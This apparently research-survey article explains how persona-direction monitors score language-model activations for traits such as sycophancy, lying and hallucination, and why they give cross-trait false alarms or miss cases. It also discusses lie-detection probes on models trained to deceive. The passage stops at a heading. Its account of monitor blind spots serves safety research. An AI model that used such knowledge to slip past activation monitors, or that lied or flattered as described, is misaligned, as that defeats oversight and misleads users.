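# Cross-trait false alarms when monitoring language-model activations along persona directions

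## How a trait direction becomes a monitor

A persona direction, also called a persona vector, is a direction in a language model's internal activity that goes with a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or a habit of making things up. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding such directions, which many later studies follow. A persona direction can be used to score any response on its trait. A trait monitor raises an alarm when that score is above a threshold.

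A monitor for one trait can also go off on a response that shows a different one. For example, a sycophancy monitor might flag a response that contains an invented date but no flattery. Such alarms may be a defect to remove or a useful hint of wider misbehaviour, depending a lot on how the score is computed.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba that turns up in much of this research, has 28 of them. No layer starts afresh: each computes something and adds the result to what it received. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

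$$h' = h + \mathrm{MHA}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here *h* holds the incoming vectors, MHA (multi-head attention) brings in information from other tokens, and MLP (a small neural network) processes each token on its own. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. In the four main models that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, an activation contains 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Izawa and colleagues point out that the residual stream mixes persona with knowledge, notions of time and place, and truthfulness.

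Persona directions assume that a trait corresponds to a roughly straight line through activation space, and there is decent support for this. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions after only 0.22% of a model's pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model by adding them to its activations as it wrote. But a direction may capture only one end of a trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a direction for altruism and found that a model told to be selfish scored about the same on it as a model given no instruction. They suggest that selfishness may lie on a different axis.

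### From a written description to a direction

The pipeline starts with a description of the trait in English, a sentence or a paragraph long. For example, Sun and Zhang described altruistic responses as those that stress benefiting others, often at a cost to the speaker, with no expectation of return. A capable language model can then turn the description into questions likely to bring the trait out and into opposing system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's first message). For sycophancy, one prompt instructs the model to make pleasing the user its main goal, and the other to put accuracy first, even when that means disagreeing. The standard recipe, as Izawa and colleagues restate it, uses five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which gives 200 responses, half of them from a model instructed to show the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the same approach to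 240 traits.

A separate judge model, often OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and usually for coherence. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, keep a response only if it scores at least 50 on both. Sun and Zhang keep a pair only if the response meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its opposite scores below 50.

The filter is there because models do not always follow instructions. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" direction from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil responses needed for the subtraction. They instead took the direction from a fine-tuned copy that was less likely to refuse, and it worked when they added it to the original model.

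When Sun and Zhang steered a model towards forgiveness, the judge's ratings rose while the model's choices in several games became less forgiving. A direction based on a judge's labels may therefore track how a response sounds more than what the model does.

The remaining steps are arithmetic. Researchers run the surviving responses through the model, average the activations over the tokens of each response, and average again over all responses in each group. The direction is the difference in means:

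$$v = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x \in D^{+}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x \in D^{-}} h(x)$$

where *D⁺* is the set of responses that show the trait, *D⁻* the set that do not, and *h(x)* the average activation of response *x* at the chosen layer. Dividing *v* by its own length gives a direction *d* of length one. The score of a new activation *a* is its projection onto *d*, which is to say their dot product:

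$$d = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad s = a \cdot d = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the trait responses average (4, 5) while the others average (1, 1). Then *v* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *d* is (0.6, 0.8). A response at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A response at (5, 0) scores 3.0, although it is far from the trait responses. Moving an activation at right angles to *d* doesn't change its score, but anything that pushes it partly along *d* raises the score, whatever the cause. Directions for different traits are generally not at right angles to each other, so a shift along one trait's direction can raise the score for another and cause a false alarm.

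Some groups, including Sun and Zhang, do not divide by the direction's length. This is harmless for a single trait because it multiplies every score by the same constant. Comparing raw scores between traits is a bad idea with or without the division. *Neural Transparency* (2025) did normalise and still found substantially different scales across traits, so each trait needs its own threshold.

A monitor also requires a choice of layer, and papers choose it differently. Wu and Henriksson take a layer about halfway up. Nghiem and colleagues steer with the direction at several layers and pick one where the effect is strong and the text stays coherent. *Neural Transparency* fits a regression at each layer and keeps the one whose scores best predict how strongly the trait appears. The regression seems the better criterion for a monitor, because the layer where steering changes the output most may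 not be the layer where the score best distinguishes responses. The best layer also varies between models. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 20 was most often best for steering in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Even within Qwen2.5-7B, Izawa and colleagues use layer 20 for evil and sycophancy but layer 16 for hallucination, so two monitors on one model may use activations from different layers.

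### Before the reply or after it

Wu and Henriksson distinguish three ways to take the activation: averaged over the prompt, at the last prompt token, or averaged over the response. The last two matter most for monitoring, and they measure different things.

A score taken at the last prompt token is a forecast, because the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. *Neural Transparency* takes the score at the final token of a system prompt to predict what sort of chatbot the prompt will produce. Nghiem and colleagues also read the last prompt token. One reason they give for using activations is that activations should be less affected than written answers when a model behaves well because it is being tested. The forecast cannot detect a fabrication that begins in the fourth paragraph of the response.

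A response average describes the text that the model produced, so it is available later than a reading at the last prompt token and depends more on wording. It also dilutes short expressions of a trait. If a model invents a 20-token citation in a 400-token answer, those tokens carry 5% of the weight in the average. A researcher who extracts a direction from response averages and then applies it at the last prompt token also assumes that the trait is represented the same way in both places.

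### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

These three traits recur throughout the literature. Their definitions are narrower than everyday usage in some respects and broader in others. The table gives condensed definitions from Izawa and colleagues, along with opposite poles and test questions from Zeng and colleagues.

| Trait | What counts as showing it | What counts as the opposite | A test question asks |
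|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering, out of malice | Declining harmful framings and putting the user's safety first | what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash |
| Sycophancy | Putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement, even at the cost of accuracy | Holding to accurate positions and disagreeing respectfully | whether the user is right that social media has made society shallow |
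| Hallucination | Fabricating facts when unsure, in order to appear knowledgeable | Admitting uncertainty and abstaining when evidence is thin | what Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy said |

The full definition of evil is extreme and includes the model enjoying human pain. The definition of hallucination includes a motive, the wish to look knowledgeable, which many researchers would not require. The definitions of sycophancy and hallucination both include inaccuracy, so the two traits overlap even before anyone measures activations.

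A hallucination direction from the standard pipeline may capture fabrication on request better than it captures honest error. Wu and Henriksson prompt the model to make up a plausible answer when it does not know, but ordinary hallucination involves no such instruction. *Representations in Motion* (2026) uses hallucination as a negative control for lying and sycophancy because it does not arise from an instruction to alter the answer.

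### Thresholds and error rates

The operator then picks a threshold score for the alarm. The true positive rate is the share of responses with the trait that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of responses without the trait that set it off. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so the choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a wasted investigation, and on how rare the trait is. For example, if 100 of 10,000 responses are sycophantic, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

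AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates positive from negative cases, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three sycophantic responses score 5, 4 and 2, and two non-sycophantic responses score 3 and 1, the sycophantic response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

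A monitor's test score depends on which negatives the test includes. The usual negatives are responses from a model instructed to show the opposite of the trait, and a persona direction can look flawless against those. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out data for its eight directions. That figure doesn't show whether the sycophancy monitor gives a false alarm on a hallucination. Checking that requires a cross-trait matrix, a table of every monitor's performance on test sets for every trait.

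*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) shows how an average over negatives can hide a detector's failure on one kind of negative. One of its lie detectors, a persona direction, flagged 88% of the lies in a benchmark and achieved a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.910. But it had learned to spot denials, and it also flagged 95% of the honest answers in which the model truthfully denied knowing something. These were only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so the overall false positive rate was about 6%. On a subset with the wording held constant, the paper's persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than directions chosen at random, which reached 0.733.

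### Correct alarms and false ones

Suppose an operator runs a sycophancy monitor and a hallucination monitor on the same model, and consider three invented exchanges.

A user shares a hopeless business plan, and the model calls it brilliant without inventing any facts. The sycophancy monitor correctly raises an alarm.

Another user insists that Einstein wrote a secret paper on telepathy. The model agrees warmly and makes up the paper's contents. In this case of co-occurrence, both monitors go off correctly because the response shows both traits.

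A third user asks when a small town was founded, and the model invents a year and a founder. The hallucination monitor should go off. If the sycophancy monitor also goes off, that is a cross-trait false alarm, because the user expressed no opinion for the model to agree with.

Both monitors raise an alarm in the Einstein exchange and in the town exchange, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires a separate label for each trait on each response. A test set labeled only for hallucination will therefore count some genuine sycophancy as monitor error, or some monitor error as genuine sycophancy.

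The difference matters because the repairs differ. For sycophancy, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests auditing and reweighting the preference data used in training, checking the rubrics of automated judges, and putting safeguards on what a model remembers about its user. *MONICA* (2025), a paper on real-time monitoring of sycophancy in reasoning models, uses fine-tuning on about 2,000 preference pairs that favour independent and factual answers as a comparison method. None of these is an obvious fix for the model that invented a founding date, which needs to abstain or look the answer up when it does not know. A team that trusts the false alarm could spend weeks removing flattery from its preference data without reducing the fabrications.

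### Three uses of one score

The most direct use of a trait direction is to monitor live responses. The model has already computed the activations, so each additional trait requires only one dot product, and the operator can block, rewrite or review any response whose score crosses the threshold. The trait's name matters here because the operator relies on it to choose what to do with the response.

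During fine-tuning, the monitor raises alarms about the model itself rather than a single response. It measures the drift since training began, Δs = s(now) − s(start), on prompts unrelated to the traits. Nghiem and colleagues run 115 such prompts every ten training steps and feed the drift along seven directions into a regression. The regression predicts the rate of emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. On 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, or roughly four misses and five false alarms.

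The monitor has been proposed as a low-compute check that triggers more demanding behavioural tests, and for that purpose it hardly matters which trait moved. But harmless fine-tuning can also shift the scores considerably, and in a matched comparison, telling harmful runs from benign ones required looking at changes across the seven-trait profile. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that all such methods require access to the model's internals, which most outside customers don't have.

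Screening training data happens before any fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two ways of scoring a training example that consists of a prompt *x* and an answer *y*:

$$\text{vector filter: } v \cdot a(x, y) \qquad\quad \text{projection difference: } v \cdot [\,a(x, y) - a(x, y')\,]$$

where *y′* is the answer that the model would have written by itself. Subtracting it makes sense, because a sycophantic example teaches little to a model that would have been just as sycophantic unprompted. It also means generating an answer for every example: 142 seconds per thousand examples in their test, against 57 for the plain filter and 1,161 for influence functions, the classical method. Removing the top-scoring examples substantially lowered evil and sycophancy in the retrained models. This does not always work. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral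 Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) removed 60,000 examples with a related activation score and sycophancy did not fall, apparently because the behaviour was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored twenty sets of wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Within each subject, the dishonesty score rose as the answers became more wrong, but every sports set scored below zero, so no single threshold would work for all four subjects. They then compared two kinds of training data that assert the same false fact. One came from a model instructed to state the falsehood and never qualify it, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The first kind did more damage to the models trained on it. Of the eight directions, only sycophancy separated the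 two kinds on every fact, and the researchers doubt that it was detecting the damage. It may instead have picked up the compliant tone of a model following instructions.

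## Why a score for one trait responds to another

The angle between the sycophancy and hallucination directions partly determines how often a sycophancy monitor flags an invented founding date.

### The angle between two directions

Let *d_A* and *d_B* be the directions for traits A and B, each of length one. Suppose that showing trait B moves an activation *a* by a distance *b* along *d_B*. Trait A's score then becomes

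$$s_A' = (a + b\,d_B)\cdot d_A = s_A + b\,(d_A \cdot d_B) = s_A + b\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the directions. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposed. So trait A's score moves by *b* times the cosine, although the response does not show trait A at all.

In an invented example, trait A's score averages 0 on neutral text, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Each trait shifts the activation by 4 along its own direction, and trait A's alarm has a threshold of 2.

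| Text | Cosine between A and B | Average of A's score | Share that sets off A's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | any | 0 | 2.3% |
| Shows A only | any | 4 | 97.7% |
| Shows B only | 0.25 | 1 | 16% |
| Shows B only | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| Shows B only | −0.5 | −2 | under 0.01% |
| Shows A and B | −0.5 | 2 | 50% |

Even a cosine of 0.25 multiplies the false alarm rate by seven. When the cosine is negative, trait B cancels half of trait A's signal, and the monitor misses half of the responses that show both traits.

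The problem would hardly show in AUROC. At a cosine of 0.5, a random A-only response still outscores a random B-only response 92% of the time, but half of the B-only responses set off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 4 would lower that rate back to 2.3%, but the monitor would then miss half of the cases of A.

For directions built as a difference in means, trait B's average effect on trait A's score can be calculated exactly. The direction *v_B* is the mean activation of responses that show B minus the mean activation of responses that show its opposite, so trait A's average score differs between the two groups by the length of *v_B* times the cosine between the two directions. This holds only for the responses used to extract *v_B*, with both directions at the same layer. A hallucination in live use may shift the activation somewhat differently.

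Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.017. Measured values are often far larger. *PERSONA* (2026), a paper on controlling personality by adding and subtracting trait vectors, reports +0.751 between calm and dependable, +0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless. In the invented example, a cosine of 0.751 would produce false alarms on 84% of B-only responses. *PERSONA* attributes these values to stereotypes in the training text rather than to flaws in the vectors. That may well be right, but a monitor for dependability would still respond to calm.

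The cosine between two trait directions also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, found that the same pair could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Its trait vectors also varied more in length than its tone vectors, especially in early layers. Length matters because the error is the distance a trait moves activations multiplied by the cosine, so a trait that moves them a long way can set off another trait's alarm even at a modest cosine.

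### Orthogonal directions with correlated scores

It is tempting to assume that orthogonal directions give independent scores, but they need not. Responses differ in subject, length, formality and much else besides the two traits, and any of these can move both scores at once. Let μ be the average activation. The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

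$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d_A^\top (a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top d_B\,\big] = d_A^\top \Sigma\, d_B$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. If activations varied equally in every direction, with variance σ², this would reduce to σ² cos θ, and orthogonal directions would give uncorrelated scores. Activations do not vary equally in every direction.

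Suppose *d_A* and *d_B* are orthogonal, and there is background noise of variance 1 in every direction. Responses also vary in formality, with a standard deviation of 3, along a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with both trait directions. Each score then has a variance of 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 3.25, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25. The scores therefore have a correlation of 0.69 even though the trait directions are orthogonal. With the threshold still at 2, each monitor's false alarm rate on neutral text rises from 2.3% to 13%, and both monitors often flag the same formal responses.

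*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) shows in a short lemma about image classifiers that a linear classifier can be exactly orthogonal to a concept's direction and still give outputs that depend statistically on that concept's score. For language models, *The Assistant Axis* includes a measurement that suggests how much persona-related variation could produce such dependence. The researchers built a space from vectors for several hundred character roles and examined 18,777 ordinary chat replies. The components of that space accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in the activations, depending on the model, so ordinary replies vary a good deal along persona-related lines even when nobody asks for a persona.

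Traits can overlap in behaviour even when their directions do not. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) derived vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No pair had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering with one vector changed behaviour associated with others. The paper attributes this to several distinct vectors pushing the model into the same general pattern of behaviour. This is evidence about steering, not monitoring, but it suggests that some apparent false alarms will turn out to be cases where the model really does show both traits.

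### What else the prompts change

Part of the overlap between directions comes from how researchers elicit the traits. A system prompt that demands sycophancy makes a model more flattering, but it probably also makes the model warmer, wordier, more willing to go along with a dubious request, and less like its usual assistant persona. The subtraction that produces the direction keeps every difference between the two groups of responses, whether or not it is part of the trait.

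Suppose two traits have nothing in common, but their prompts add the same contamination *c*:

$$v_A = t_A + c, \qquad v_B = t_B + c, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2}$$

Here *t_A* and *t_B* are the true trait components. They are orthogonal to each other and to *c*, and have the same length ‖*t*‖. The cosine is 0.2 if the contamination is half as long as the trait component, and 0.5 if they are equally long. In the table above, a cosine of 0.5 meant a false alarm on half of the responses.

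How many false alarms the contamination causes in practice depends on what it consists of. If *c* is the model's reaction to being told to play a part, a spontaneous hallucination doesn't include it, and the cosine overstates the risk of a false alarm. A harmless request to talk like a pirate might still raise both scores. If *c* is a warm tone, any warm reply will raise both scores, even if it is accurate.

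Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report what looks like severe contamination. They studied six internal states, such as a model's awareness that it is being evaluated or its sense of the risk involved. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question but framed it differently. For example, one version of a mathematics question stated that the answer would be scored, and the other presented it as a casual question from a friend. They then ran a principal component analysis on the six mean differences. The first component, which is the single line that accounts for the most variance, captured between 68% and 97% of it. Li and colleagues interpret this component as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt.

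That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. Both versions of each question carried an added framing, so it is unclear why "modified" should distinguish them. Because the analysis used the raw differences, one mean difference much longer than the other five would also produce a high figure.

Li and colleagues also trained a logistic regression for each state. They concluded that the six states are structurally independent because the resulting directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine below 0.06 in every model and a maximum of 0.25. But vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal by default, even when they are mostly noise. In the smallest model, the cosines were all below 0.08 even though the classifiers averaged only 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The low cosines in that model are therefore little evidence of how well it separates the states.

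Directions from a regression generally do not point along the average shift that a trait causes. Predicting how far trait B moves trait A's score therefore requires the dot product of A's regression weights with B's mean difference. The cosine between the two traits' regression weights can be zero even when this dot product is large.

The cosine between two trait directions depends on how the directions were extracted as well as on the traits, which may help explain why studies disagree about how much personality directions overlap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to obtain approximately orthogonal directions for the Big Five, the broad factors psychologists use to summarise personality. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found non-trivial correlations between some of its directions, including those for two Big Five traits, agreeableness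 and openness.

Compliance is a particular problem for harmful traits, because a direction built only from responses the model is willing to write may partly measure that willingness. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for hundreds of trait scales from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each scale running between two poles such as cowardly and brave. On 54 scales, one pole was ethically worse than the other. When the prompt named only the trait, the model gave too few usable responses for the harmful pole on 18 of the 54.

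Geng and colleagues got around the refusals by also naming a fictional character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. All 54 harmful poles then produced enough responses. But a character has more than one trait, so naming one introduces new contamination. Directions for the same trait built from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions of different traits. This is strong evidence that the directions track the trait, but also that any single pair of characters contributes a lot besides the trait. They averaged over five pairs, which dilutes the quirks of each. They also tried to reject test scenarios in which one pole would look more ethical or more competent, which should keep general approval and disapproval out of the contrast.

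### When two properties always coincide

More data will not separate a trait from an unwanted property that is present in every positive example and absent from every negative one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe (a classifier trained on activations) detects features that correlate with its label, and that some of these correlations will be spurious because the space has so many dimensions. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examines the extreme case, where two properties agree on every training example, and calls it perfect aliasing.

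In the experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes to recover the true bit from the model's activations just before it answered. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one.

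With rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposites. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to rivals in every evaluated trial. At the model's final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 as a detector of the truth, averaged over three training runs, meaning it ranked almost every pair of trials in the wrong order. The same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, since the two scores must add up to one when the labels are reversed. Probes trained on both ally and rival conversations detected the truth with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

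The same ambiguity affects a difference in means, and there the algebra is short. Suppose a true bit of 1 moves the activation by *t* and a true bit of 0 by −*t*, while the prescribed answer moves it by *p* or −*p* in the same way. In ally conversations the signs always agree, so the direction comes out proportional to *t* + *p*. In rival conversations the signs disagree, and the gap in average score between a true 1 and a true 0 is proportional to

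$$(t + p)\cdot(t - p) = \lVert t \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2$$

In rival conversations, the direction detects truth if truth (*t*) moves the activation further than the prescribed answer (*p*) does. Otherwise, it ranks true and false answers backwards. In an even mix of ally and rival conversations, *p* cancels out of the averages and leaves *t*.

Jayabahu used logistic regression, so this formula doesn't describe those probes exactly, but the probes did show both outcomes. In two other trained models, which gave every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit, the ally-trained probe still detected the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The probes trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, so separating the two properties may not account for all of the improvement. In the main experiments, the prompt states the secret bit outright, so a successful probe might be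 reading a leftover copy of the prompt. Another limit is that the model's answers are only one character long. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the failures of truth probes in other studies.

If the sycophantic responses in an extraction set are all warm and inaccurate, and their opposites are all cool and accurate, the sycophancy direction combines flattery, warmth and inaccuracy. A response with an invented founding date can then score higher for sycophancy just because it is inaccurate. Testing on held-out responses from the same prompts won't reveal this, because the same properties occur together there too. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

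Adding warm but accurate responses, and cool but inaccurate ones, would separate warmth from inaccuracy. Jayabahu points out that a team monitoring for deception may have no labelled examples of deception to add, whereas persona researchers can usually prompt for the combination they lack. They still have to think of the confounding property first.

### The geometry of large trait sets

With many traits, the pairwise cosines become unwieldy, and researchers summarise them by asking how many independent directions the set really contains. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, did this for eight personas that correspond to stages of problem-solving, such as planner, solver and verifier. They stacked the eight vectors into a matrix and computed its effective rank:

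$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

Each σᵢ² is the variance along one of the matrix's own orthogonal axes. If all eight axes have equal variance, the effective rank is 8. If one axis has 70% of the variance and the other seven share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 2.

The eight named scores contained the equivalent of roughly two to four independent directions. The measured values were 3.74 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 2.83 and 2.68 for two reasoning models, and 1.85 for a third, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Solver and verifier were the closest of the pairs the paper singles out, with an average cosine of about 0.75 in absolute value, compared with about 0.18 for interpreter and planner.

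Herrmann and colleagues warn that their extraction method may partly explain the low effective rank, because all eight vectors come from the same prompt template, which alone can lower it. They also used the eight persona scores over the course of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer was correct, and these scores did not clearly predict better than scores along eight random directions. This is a reason to doubt how well the persona names describe what the scores measure, although the experiment did not test for cross-trait false alarms.

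The largest set comes from Geng and colleagues, who retained 385 trait scales. The first principal component held 36.6% of the variance and the second 22%, and the effective rank was only 5.16. This suggests that the traits are related, even though the average cosine over all 73,920 pairs was 0.003.

The average cosine can be near zero even when the first component holds much of the variance, because positive and negative cosines cancel in an average. Each scale's sign is arbitrary, since listing the poles as warm to cold instead of cold to warm reverses the direction. If 384 directions all lay on a single line, with half pointing each way, their average cosine would be −0.003 and the first component would hold all of the variance.

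Squaring the cosines prevents the cancellation. For *K* vectors of equal length, the effective rank depends only on the average squared cosine:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\overline{\cos^2\theta}}$$

With *K* = 385 and an effective rank of 5.16, the average squared cosine is about 0.19, so a typical cosine is about 0.44, positive or negative. These figures are approximate because the real vectors differ in length. In the hypothetical monitor, a cosine of +0.44 gives a false alarm rate of about 40%. An average cosine near zero means only that the average of the directions is close to zero, so subtracting it would remove almost nothing.

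Much of this structure probably comes from language itself. Geng and colleagues compared the model's trait similarities with those in millions of volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 with near-synonyms excluded. The first component covers scales such as factual–exaggerating, knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy, and the second covers scales such as warm–cold and cruel–kind. Psychologists found the same two dimensions, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of each other decades ago. Because the model has learned that some traits go together, cleaner prompts will not make all trait directions orthogonal, and a monitor for exaggeration may respond to plain ignorance.

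Geng and colleagues also scored quoted dialogue from 256 characters not used in the extraction, and some of the errors look like cross-trait false alarms. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly and scored as cold, though human raters considered him warm. Aladdin's clever talk made him score as studious and disciplined. Across all 385 scales, the median correlation between a character's scores and the human ratings was 0.33.

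The 240 trait directions in *The Assistant Axis* come from three larger models. Each direction points towards its trait, so its sign is meaningful. Four components were enough to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the first component had traits expected of a well-behaved assistant at one end, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, and traits that training would discourage at the other, such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. Traits fell in a similar order along this component across models, with correlations above 0.81 between each pair of models.

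If the main difference among 240 traits is how much each resembles the default assistant, scores for several kinds of bad behaviour will tend to rise together whenever a model becomes less like that assistant. Sycophancy may be an exception. In Llama, the first component runs from agreeable to antagonistic, with "supportive" and "diplomatic" at the assistant's end. A sycophantic reply might therefore resemble the default assistant more than an honest reply does, and lower the score on a monitor for malice.

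## When sycophancy, lying and hallucination overlap

Whether an alarm for sycophancy, lying or hallucination is correct depends on what the model believed and why it answered as it did. Readers often can't determine either from the response text.

### Belief and motive

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user against the model's own belief. Lying means asserting something the model represents as false, and hallucination means making up an answer without knowing the true one. A model's "belief" is the answer it reliably gives when the prompt doesn't push it either way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Representations in Motion* samples ten answers per question and counts the question as known if at least eight are correct.

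Suppose a user says they think Antananarivo is a country, and asks whether they are right and how many people live there. Under a neutral prompt, the model reliably answers that Antananarivo is the capital of Madagascar, but it gives a different population figure every time.

| Answer | Why the model gives it | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it's a country. I don't know the population. | The user thinks so | Sycophancy and lying |
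| Yes, it's a country. I don't know the population. | The system prompt tells the model to deceive the user | Lying |
| No, it's the capital of Madagascar. It has 2,417,300 inhabitants. | The model makes up the number | Hallucination |
| Yes, it's a country. It has 2,417,300 inhabitants. | The user thinks so, and the model makes up the number | Sycophancy, lying and hallucination |

The first two answers are identical, but changing the user's opinion would make them differ. If the user had called Antananarivo a city, the sycophantic model would have agreed, while the deceptive one would still have called it a country.

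By these definitions, a model that agrees with a claim it believes to be false is always lying too, so an alarm from a monitor for lying is correct. But not every lie is sycophantic, because a model can lie to someone who has expressed no opinion.

### A shared circuit for sycophancy and lying

If sycophantic agreement is a kind of lying, the two might use the same internal components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested this in twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It examined attention heads, the separate units in each layer's attention step that each add a vector to the residual stream.

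In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the lying prompts, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. Half of the proposed answers and half of the statements are wrong, and the two sets use different trivia questions. For each head, Pandey measured how much its output at the last prompt token changes when the claim is wrong:

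$$w = \lVert W_O\,(\bar{v}^{+} - \bar{v}^{-}) \rVert$$

Here *v̄⁺* and *v̄⁻* are the head's average internal outputs for wrong and correct claims, and the matrix *W_O* converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream. In a model with *N* heads, Pandey took the top √*N* for each task, so that two unrelated rankings would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 were the same for both tasks. Across the twelve models, the two tasks shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

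The overlap seems to come from judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the lying task in Gemma-2-2B with another factual task that required this judgement, the overlap remained at 13 of 15. With a task that didn't require it, the overlap fell to 5. The overlap was weaker for prompts that explicitly instruct a model to lie, which shared between 25% and 74% of their top heads with sycophancy across seven models.

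Pandey then silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. This raised the rate at which the model agreed with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help this model resist mistaken users. But silencing them harmed only one of the two tasks, which counts slightly against the idea of a shared mechanism.

Results in other models were less clear. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with users every time they were wrong, and silencing its shared heads *lowered* that rate by 61 percentage points. Its factual accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages had no clearer effect than doing the same to random heads, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in large models.

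Path patching gives better support. It copies activations, one connection at a time, from a run with a correct claim into a run with a wrong one, and measures how far each copy restores the original answer. The effects for sycophancy and lying correlated at 0.993 across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, and at 0.988 to 0.995 in Microsoft's Phi-4.

### What the shared signal measures

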